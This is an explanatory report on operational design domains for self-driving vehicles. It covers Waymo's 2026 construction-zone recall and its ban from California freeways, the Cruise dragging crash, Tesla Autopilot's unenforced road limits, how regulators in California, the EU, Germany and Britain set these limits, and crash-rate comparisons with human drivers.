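A single fault can affect thousands of vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on the freeway construction zones, covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and puts the share with the defect at 100%. Seven of them drove into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day. An update can also introduce a fault. The school bus recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, which suggests that the August release introduced the problem.

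Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction fixes every car. Waymo began installing the construction zone update on 16 June 2026, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June, which is faster than anyone could retrain 3,871 human drivers.

A limit on fleet size reduces the harm that a shared fault can do before the operator corrects it. Suppose a hidden fault causes one serious crash every three million miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. A fleet of 4,000 cars would have such a crash every five days on average, and a fleet of 400 every fifty days. If the operator needs two weeks after the first crash to find the cause and stop the cars, the large fleet would have an average of 2.8 more serious crashes in that time, and the small one 0.28.

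The fault also goes unnoticed for longer in the small fleet. Nobody knows about it until the first crash, which comes after 50 days on average with 400 cars. A fleet limit does little to prevent the first crash from a rare fault, because that crash comes after about the same number of miles at any fleet size. The limit mainly prevents further crashes while engineers investigate, so it helps most when investigations are slow, and much less when the operator can pause all its cars within an hour.

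Fleets have grown quickly. A Waymo recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, again all with the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The construction zone recall 14 months later covered more than three times as many. The comparison is rough because the two recalls used different criteria, but a fault shared by every car could now cause a crash over far more miles of driving each day.

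Some regulators can already limit the number of cars for safety reasons. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists fleet size, location, speed and weather as limits the agency can impose when public safety requires it. Of these four, only a speed limit makes an individual crash less severe, including one caused by an undiscovered fault shared across the fleet.

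## What happens at the edge of the domain?

An operational design domain (ODD) keeps a vehicle away from danger only while the vehicle stays inside it, and conditions can change during a trip. Rain may get heavier, a road crew may close a lane, or the only open route may lead onto a road the vehicle isn't allowed to use. The automated driving system (ADS) then has to detect the change and respond, and if no human takes over, the vehicle has to stop somewhere.

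### From measurement to standstill

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks the response to a domain exit into separate claims, each of which a developer has to support with evidence. As a sequence of events, it looks like this:

1. The ADS estimates the current conditions from its sensors, its map and outside data such as weather reports.
2. It compares them with the permitted conditions and decides whether the vehicle has left the domain or is about to.
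3. If so, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the driving needed to reach a minimal risk condition.
4. The vehicle slows down, moves to a suitable place and stops.

If each step works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 96% of the time. The paper suggests tracking how many of the manoeuvres an ADS starts end in a minimal risk condition. This is a good check on the fourth step, but it misses every exit the ADS failed to recognise, because no manoeuvre began.

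Single sensor readings are unreliable, and a car that stopped for every false alarm would be a hazard itself. Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker (2026), in *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection*, who treat a work zone as a domain exit, therefore smooth the signals with an exponential moving average:

new average = α × latest reading + (1 − α) × old average

Smoothing delays the car's response. Suppose α is 0.2 and a detector gives ten readings a second, each 1 for "work zone" or 0 for "no work zone". If the car responds once the average passes 0.8, it needs eight positive readings in a row. That takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 105 km/h travels 23 metres. Subramanian and colleagues tested their method on a work zone along a straight road and on one that appears suddenly after a turn. The delay matters much more after the turn, because the car has little distance left in which to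 respond.

The response doesn't have to be a stop. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research organisation, considers a car following another on a motorway when it starts to rain. A simple formula for the gap it needs is:

safe gap = v·t + v²/2a − u²/2b

Here v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate, while u and b are the speed and braking rate of the car in front. Suppose both drive at 90 km/h and the reaction time is half a second. On a dry road, with a at 6 m/s² and b at 8 m/s², the car needs a gap of about 26 metres. If rain lowers the two rates to 4 and 6 m/s², it needs about 39 metres. A car that was keeping exactly the required gap is then 13 metres too close, although the gap hasn't changed. If the car in front keeps its speed and the car behind slows at 1 m/s², the gap is sufficient again after about 1.8 seconds,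 when the car behind is doing about 84 km/h.

Fraunhofer's researchers use two thresholds to decide whether the car drives on or starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. One is whether the car can still brake hard enough to avoid a crash if the car in front makes an emergency stop, and the other is how long it will take to restore a safe gap.

A stop can also take several forms. In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue that an ADS needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because its abilities can degrade in different ways. A car with one dirty camera might reach the next car park at low speed, while a car that can no longer steer reliably has to brake in its lane. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that a vehicle expected to keep driving after a fault needs more working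 parts than one that only has to stop.

### Four strategies for staying inside

*Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposed four general strategies for ensuring that an ADS does not leave its ODD. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of the Swedish research project behind that paper, describes them briefly. In the table, the speed limit example is Warg's, and the others show how the strategies might apply to a campus shuttle.

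| Strategy | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the driving function | A top speed of 60 km/h | Speed control |
| Check the condition before accepting the trip | No trip if heavy rain is likely | A forecast |
| Define the condition in advance | Only mapped campus roads | A correct map and positioning |
| Measure the condition while driving | Stop if fog gets too thick | Sensors |

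The same condition may need more than one strategy. A rain forecast is probably enough for a ten-minute loop around a campus, but a lorry on a four-hour trip also has to measure the rain as it drives. An operator can put planned roadworks on the map before the car sets off, but a lane that the police closed five minutes ago may be visible only to the car's sensors.

Measuring while driving is the weakest of the four methods, because it has to work at the moment the danger appears. Developers need it for conditions that change quickly, but they can handle as much as possible with the other three. A slow shuttle on a fixed loop needs much less run-time monitoring to stay in its domain than a robotaxi whose domain covers half a state.

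### Handing over to a human

Some vehicles have a human who can drive the rest of the way. In Warg's example, a user drives a lorry onto the highway and asks the ADS to take over. The ADS checks that it can, then tells the user, who lets go of the controls. It keeps checking that the lorry is inside the ODD and will remain there. When the lorry nears the end of the domain, the ADS asks the user to drive. If the user doesn't, the lorry slows to a standstill in its lane.

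Warg describes three hazards in such handovers:

- **Mode confusion:** the human and the ADS have different beliefs about which of them is driving.
- **Unfair transition:** one of them has to take control without being ready or able to drive.
- **Stuck in transition:** the handover takes so long that it impairs the driving.

These hazards are more serious for a Level 3 vehicle than for this Level 4 lorry, which can stop without help. For Level 3 driving on motorways, UN Regulation 157 normally gives the human at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre.

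At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds the human has to take over, but the regulation requires a detection range of only 150 metres, or about four seconds' travel. If unmapped roadworks come into view at that distance, the car will reach them before the ten seconds are up, so it has to brake or steer by itself. Handover works much better for exits from the domain that the system can predict, such as the end of the motorway. For these, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before the boundary if nobody responds.

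### Limits that the system has to notice

Many ODD limits work only if the system detects that they apply, so, unlike a median barrier, they depend on the abilities they are supposed to compensate for. A vehicle that leaves its domain without detecting it may still seem to drive normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an ADS that can still drive outside its domain but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a fault then occurs, a safe stop may depend on luck. Such an exit could go unnoticed for many trips because it causes no trouble until something else goes wrong.

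The paper also points out that a vehicle near the boundary might go in and out of its domain many times without detecting it. Even with perfect detection, a shuttle with a rain limit of 7.6 mm per hour could start and stop repeatedly as the rain varied around that value. Engineers usually solve this kind of problem with two thresholds, such as stopping above 7.6 mm per hour and starting again only below 6.

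The written limit may also not match the point at which the software starts to fail. Modern perception software learns from examples, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, notes that developers mostly use machine learning where they cannot fully specify the conditions. Limits for the whole system, such as visibility, therefore don't always match the range of images the software can handle. A low sun on a wet road might cause errors even when every condition in the ODD is met. One remedy is to translate the ODD into requirements for the images and monitor those too.

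A car can also detect a hazard and still respond wrongly. The NHTSA filing for the May 2026 flood recall describes cars that slowed but might not stop after detecting a flooded lane that was possibly too deep to cross.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service tested all of this on public roads. It began carrying passengers around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and later added Miami and Austin.

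According to the recall filing with NHTSA, one Waymo car in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks, bringing the total to at least 13. *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (Johns, 2026) describes passenger Elliot Slade's ride on Highway 101 that month. Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up, despite signs and lights.

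Waymo again paused freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The announcement came a day after the company suspended all rides in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooded roads (SFist, 2026).

In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, every one capable of driverless freeway trips. The filing lists two causes, which may have occurred together: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it may be inside one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

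It is unclear when Waymo returned to freeways. The company told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and other outlets also date it to late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The corrections did not last. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another came up behind a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all lanes to slow traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes a widely shared video of the Waymo trying to get past the police. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, an officer swerved in front of the car to slow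 it down.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV has set no date for a return, which depends on evidence that the cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles.

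Waymo said that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but this is weak evidence about the danger. Even if each of the three entries on US 101 had had a one in three chance of ending in a collision, there would have been about a 30% chance of no collisions at all. The possible harm was also large. On the pooled curve, a person on foot who is hit at 80 km/h has about a 90% risk of death, and freeway traffic is often faster.

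### An exit, or a failure inside the domain?

The cars made undetected exits if Waymo's domain excludes roadworks; otherwise, they drove badly in conditions they were supposed to handle.

The documents support the second reading. Waymo's filed ODD includes freeways and does not exclude roadworks. The DMV also asks for proof that the cars can respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

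There is still a case for calling them exits. The filing covers roads accessible for ride-hailing, and a closed lane is accessible only to the road crew. Waymo can also set narrower limits, and after April it was trying to keep its cars out of planned closures. A car that then entered a planned closure crossed the company's limit, even if it stayed within the one the state had approved.

The distinction affects what the developer has to fix. If roadworks are outside the domain, the developer only needs a reliable way to avoid them, such as a daily list of closures. If they are inside, the cars must also be able to drive next to them, for instance by merging early or obeying a worker with a sign. A robotaxi service on busy freeways almost certainly needs cars that can do this, because roadworks are too common to avoid and some begin without notice. The November incidents are therefore best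 described as failures within the domain, and a more precise ODD would not have prevented them.

The four strategies help explain why the corrections fell short. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a complete and current list of them could have kept the cars away. The Bay Area cars drove between cones in plain view, and the last defence there was what the cars perceived and how their software ranked the hazards. Waymo worked on both methods in the summer, but its cars still entered a closure in November.

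The DMV's order bans the car from freeways altogether. This is a much simpler rule to follow, because the car can comply using its map, without having to recognise traffic cones. The ban is therefore more reliable than the restriction it replaces, but it also rules out all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

### When stopping causes harm

The safety of a minimal risk condition depends on where the vehicle stops. A car braking gently from 105 km/h, at 2 m/s², takes about 15 seconds and more than 200 metres to stop. If it stops in a freeway lane and a lorry hits it at 105 km/h, the impact changes the car's speed by almost 105 km/h. The wording of the international rules has started to reflect this. An amendment to the draft UN regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

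A stop can cause trouble even when the ADS stays within its limits. One evening in April 2024, seven Waymo cars returning to their depot in San Francisco reached a closed road. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the only way around it was the freeway, which they were not yet allowed to use without a human driver. They pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking several other drivers. Waymo's roadside team cleared the road within about half an hour.

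The worst known case happened on 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco. A human-driven car hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after some collisions, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7 mph (11 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

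Engineers who investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a side impact, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Its attempt to reach a minimal risk condition caused much of the harm. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

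The robotaxi was on a city street of the kind Cruise had approval for, so it had not left its domain. A lower speed cap would have made little difference to the dragging, because the car moved more slowly than most shuttles do. Vision Zero's safe speeds are based on the forces in an impact, and they offer little protection to someone already under the vehicle.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stalled at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening. According to Waymo, its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. eWeek's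 *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* instead attributes the stoppage to the cars' inability to drive without signals.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car normally needs help once in five hours of driving, and a person takes half a minute to answer each request. The average load would keep fewer than two people busy. If a power cut makes each car ask for help after every ten minutes of driving, the work would keep 50 people busy. A staff of 20 could answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car would wait about 15 minutes for every ten it drove, and about 600 cars would be stopped at any moment.

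Asking for help is a reasonable precaution for one car at one dark junction. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) proposes combining automated driving with remote human drivers so that vehicles can operate in more conditions. But a domain that relies on remote staff also depends on how many cars need help at once, and none of the ODD formats described earlier requires a limit on that number. After the power cut, Waymo said it would send its cars outage information so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces requests for help but leaves more decisions to the software.

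## Who sets the boundary, and who can tighten it?

In most places the manufacturer writes the operational design domain (ODD) for its own vehicle. Some authorities must approve the domain before the vehicle carries passengers, and some can shrink it later. The US federal government mostly waits for signs of a defect before acting. For driver-assistance systems, the limits may appear only in the owner's manual, and the car might do nothing to enforce them.

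### What a California permit covers

California ties each permit to the domain that the manufacturer declares. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves in areas outside that domain. For conditions such as fog, wet roads and construction zones, the manufacturer may instead describe how the vehicle will safely stop driving itself if it meets conditions outside the domain.

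The DMV approves the application if it is complete and the agency is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". The DMV may ask outside experts to review the safety case, but it starts from the manufacturer's proposal.

The manufacturer needs a new application for most ways of widening the domain, including adding areas or types of road, removing a restricted condition, and changing the hours of operation. For speed, it has to apply only if it raises the vehicle's maximum by more than 15 mph. Under that clause, a vehicle approved for 25 mph (40 km/h) could go to 40 mph (64 km/h) without a new application. On the pooled pedestrian curve, the risk of death in an unbraked impact would rise from a little above 10% to more than 60%. The DMV's approval of road types may prevent some such increases, but the 15 mph threshold is the same at every starting speed, even though the starting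 speed greatly affects how much danger the increase adds for a pedestrian.

The state sets part of the domain for heavy lorries, as UN Regulation 157 does for motorway systems. Driverless lorries must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fuelling stations. This keeps the heaviest vehicles off many of the streets where people walk and cycle, even if the manufacturer thinks its software can handle them.

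Cities have much less say. The manufacturer must send local authorities the ODD, a list of the roads it will use, the starting date and the hours of operation, but the authorities cannot refuse. San Diego's transit agency objected to this in 2026, when Waymo sought permission to carry paying passengers in the larger area that the DMV had approved the previous November. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolley tracks, as they had blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut. It also wanted local governments to have a say in whether the service came.

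The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport in the state, set the protest aside. According to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements, because the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. But the DMV had approved the larger area a month before the power cut. The commission's staff did ask Waymo how it would protect riders during such disruptions. They approved the plan in August, and no one had to decide at that stage whether San Diego's tracks belonged in the domain.

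### Shrinking a domain after approval

The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, explains that until April 2026 the DMV had no formal power milder than suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023, Cruise's robotaxis blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to stop the service altogether, so it negotiated a 50% cut in the fleet, which it could not have imposed without Cruise's agreement.

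The new rules let the DMV order such a cut. The DMV can also remove areas, road types or weather conditions from the domain, shorten the hours, or require a test driver or other support staff in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these limits at once, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer submits data on how it fixed the problem.

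The regulation's list of restrictions doesn't include speed, although the California DMV's announcement of the rules does. The list is open-ended, so the agency can presumably still impose a speed cap.

A partial restriction is easier to justify than a suspension because it leaves most of the service running. That should make the DMV more willing to act early. The risk is that a regulator keeps narrowing the domain after each incident when the underlying fault would also appear on other roads.

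### Two minutes to leave an emergency zone

Local officials gained one real power over the boundary through a 2024 state law, AB 1777, and the DMV's new rules. An emergency official can send a manufacturer an electronic message marking out an area, such as the area around a fire. Any of the manufacturer's cars inside must leave, and none may enter until the closure ends. The official sets how long the closure lasts and can extend it.

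The manufacturer has two minutes from receiving the message to send the instruction to its fleet. The rule sets no time limit for clearing the zone. At 50 km/h a car covers 1.7 km in two minutes, so some cars may enter the zone after the official sends the message. Cars inside still have to find a way out around blocked streets and hoses.

An emergency geofence, like the freeway ban, doesn't require the car to recognise the hazard, but it does require a data connection. Someone who can see the scene draws the boundary, so the geofence can cover a closure that no map could have shown that morning.

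It does not help when a car has stopped and cannot continue. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly paper. Dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, the rules have required manufacturers to certify that staff will answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and can immobilise a car or have it moved.

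### Germany, the European Union and Great Britain

Under Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, the federal vehicle authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and the authority responsible under state law must approve the area where it will run. The vehicle's keeper applies for the area's approval, so a town's bus company could apply for a shuttle that somebody else built. This division between vehicle and area is close to the distinction between an ODD and a target operating domain.

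EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it covers vehicles for predefined areas, vehicles on predefined routes between hubs, and automated parking in predefined car parks. The manufacturer describes the ODD, and the approval authority checks the system against it. The regulation leaves member states free to regulate how these vehicles circulate and doesn't require them to designate any areas, so EU approval alone doesn't guarantee that a vehicle can operate in a given city. The 2022 version also covered only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

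Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally by itself, and the authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which each feature may do so. The transport secretary can later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. For services that resemble taxis, the Act also requires the consent of the local licensing authority, which is the kind of say San Diego wanted. Much of the system depends on secondary legislation, and the government has aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before that.

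Waymo argued in California that a local veto would produce a patchwork of rules, and a car that had to stop at the border of every suburb that had banned it would be of little use for crossing a metropolitan area. Germany's model limits this problem by giving the decision to state-level authorities, but someone must still examine each area.

### No federal approval of the domain

The US federal government has no comparable step. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the federal safety standards, which cover equipment and crash protection, not where a vehicle's software may drive. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* adds that there are no federal requirements for managing safety risks when companies test automated vehicles on public roads. Developers may send NHTSA safety self-assessments, but the agency doesn't evaluate them, and many contain little meaningful technical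 information.

For example, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. It told NHTSA that it had certified the cars and planned to add more vehicles and locations. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an examination of the certification, including whether some standards really don't apply to such a car, but does not cover whether the streets of Austin are a suitable domain.

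NHTSA can still act on a safety defect, and a defect may concern how a car behaves in a certain place. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, citing three video links, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is right, this process could lead to a correction, but only after the cars have already sped through school zones. States can ask for more in advance, as California does.

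### A limit that exists only in the manual

The federal approach has had its longest test with driver assistance. Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry turning across its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The road, US-27A, has two lanes each way and a wide grass median, but also junctions and private driveways. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, and the car struck the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) without braking.

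The owner's manual told drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, where there is no crossing traffic. According to the NTSB, however, the software had "no hard constraint" on the type of road. Tesla did restrict Autopilot based on other conditions, such as seat belt use and speed. The car also had satellite positioning and road data that it could have used to identify the type of road and enforce the limit.

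At Williston, Tesla relied on the driver to use Autopilot only on the roads it was intended for and to supervise it, and he did neither. In 37 minutes of automated driving, the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. Investigators calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the lorry and respond. They could not tell whether he didn't know the manual's advice or ignored it.

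The difference hardly matters for safety. A written warning is an active measure in Haddon's sense, because the driver has to remember it on every trip while the car keeps offering the feature. Under Vision Zero's third rule, designers have a reason to do more when a driver disregards the warning. Limiting the harm would have been difficult here, because even the trailer side guards researchers had tested were typically designed for impacts at 35 mph (56 km/h). Keeping Autopilot off roads with crossing traffic would have removed the hazard without better sensors, provided the driver then drove attentively himself.

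In 2017 the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems build in safeguards that limit the systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards. The NTSB investigates accidents and cannot order either step. NHTSA had closed its own investigation that January without finding a defect, partly because no manufacturer it surveyed had designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic. That finding concerned whether the systems worked as designed and left open whether drivers should be able to switch them on where the design was inadequate.

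After the crash, Tesla first made the timing of its hands-off warnings depend on the type of road. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

A very similar crash followed on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A Model 3 on Autopilot, travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h), hit a lorry that was crossing the highway from a farm's access road. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. It lists two contributing factors, Tesla's failure to limit where the system could operate and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits.

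The NTSB had sent its recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers. Krisher (2021) reported in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* that the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021 to press for action. The other five carmakers had described what they would do, but Tesla had not officially responded, according to The Trucker. Tesla generally maintained that Autopilot only assists drivers, who should always pay attention. General Motors had meanwhile shown that a hard limit was practical, since its Super Cruise works only on roads the company has mapped for it.

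### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA began a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually examined 956 crashes and set aside about half, for instance because the data were insufficient or the other driver was at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

- **211** in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
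- **145** in which the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- **111** in which it left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse. The crashes on slippery roads also concern the operational design domain, because NHTSA found that drivers were using the system there against Tesla's recommendations. A limit on slippery roads is harder to enforce than one on road type because a map cannot show that a road is wet.

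Tesla did not agree with the analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had built with Autosteer for the US market. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) contains Tesla's statement that basic Autosteer is "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways". The remedy made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver, and suspended the feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Some of the checks apply outside controlled-access highways, so drivers can still use the feature there.

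NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists "Autopilot can be engaged off-highway" as one of five problems, but it lists Tesla's remedy as stricter attention requirements when the car approaches traffic controls off the highway. Stricter monitoring may help at a traffic light, but the danger at Williston and Delray Beach was a lorry crossing a fast road.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. By early May it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, nine of them frontal collisions of the kind it had investigated. The agency also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem. Determining whether it reduced the crash rate would require the number of miles driven with and without it, and NHTSA asked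 Tesla for those figures.

There is a reasonable argument for Tesla's choice. A hard limit on road type would stop attentive drivers from using lane-keeping on ordinary main roads, where it may benefit them, and map errors could make the feature switch off unexpectedly. But this argument depends on the driver monitoring, which NHTSA found too weak for a system that people could use so freely. Much less would have depended on that monitoring if Tesla had set a hard limit.

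### The manufacturer's knowledge and its interests

Manufacturers have a strong claim to draft the domain because they know which sensor works poorly in low sun and which junctions caused trouble in testing, and they can change a limit overnight. A regulator often knows far less. The California Assembly paper says the DMV learned of cars stalled in traffic only through social media and news reports. The new rules require companies to report such stops, but the agency will still rely mainly on the companies' own data.

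A manufacturer also gains from a wide domain, because it can sell more trips or a more attractive car. It has reason to be cautious too, since a bad crash can end the business, as happened at Cruise. But serious crashes are rare enough that a company may profit from an over-wide domain for years before one occurs. A company can also know its system's limits without enforcing them. Tesla stated in its manual where Autopilot was meant to work, yet let drivers use it elsewhere.

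Regulators have the opposite bias, toward refusal. People will blame an official for approving a road if someone dies on it, but hardly anyone will notice the trips, and perhaps the lives, lost because an official refused. This is one reason an agency shouldn't write the whole domain from scratch.

Narrowing a domain takes less knowledge than writing one. To close freeways to a fleet, the DMV needed evidence that the cars kept entering roadworks, but it didn't need to know why. The best arrangement is probably for the manufacturer to propose the domain and enforce it in software, while a regulator approves each extension and can shrink the domain quickly. California now comes close to this for driverless cars. For driver assistance, the NTSB asked for such enforcement in 2017, but Tesla's 2023 remedy still left the choice of road to the driver.

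## What do crash records show about vehicles kept within a domain?

Inside its operational design domain (ODD), Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable streets. The evidence is now strong, and some of it comes from researchers outside the company. It is much less clear how much of the difference comes from better driving and how much from the choice of streets, speeds and hours.

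### Waymo's record to June 2026

Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Waymo uses its reports and mileage to publish a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

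| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. They also assume that the human rate is known exactly, so they leave out errors in the human benchmark, which may well be larger than the chance variation.

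The evidence is stronger for some cities than for others. Waymo's vehicles had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, and that difference is very unlikely to be luck. They had none in Atlanta either, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

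The method comes from peer-reviewed work by Waymo's own researchers. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, notes that they found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The figures to June 2026 have the same pattern for crashes with injuries:

| Crash type | Expected | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
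|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–99%) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Waymo had nine head-on crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag, compared with an expected 13, but chance could explain the difference. A median barrier would presumably still help in these crashes, because a car that stays in its lane can't stop someone else from crossing the centre line.

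### Matching human drivers to the domain

A national average would be a poor benchmark for a fleet that drives only in certain cities. Waymo's researchers count police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates, then divide by the miles people drive there. They also weight each small area by Waymo's mileage in it. Waymo (2025) dates this adjustment to October 2024.

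The human benchmark should be weighted by where the robotaxis drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs. If they do 30% of their driving in the centre, their average is 3.2. If the robotaxis do 80% of theirs in the centre, the right benchmark for them is 5.2.

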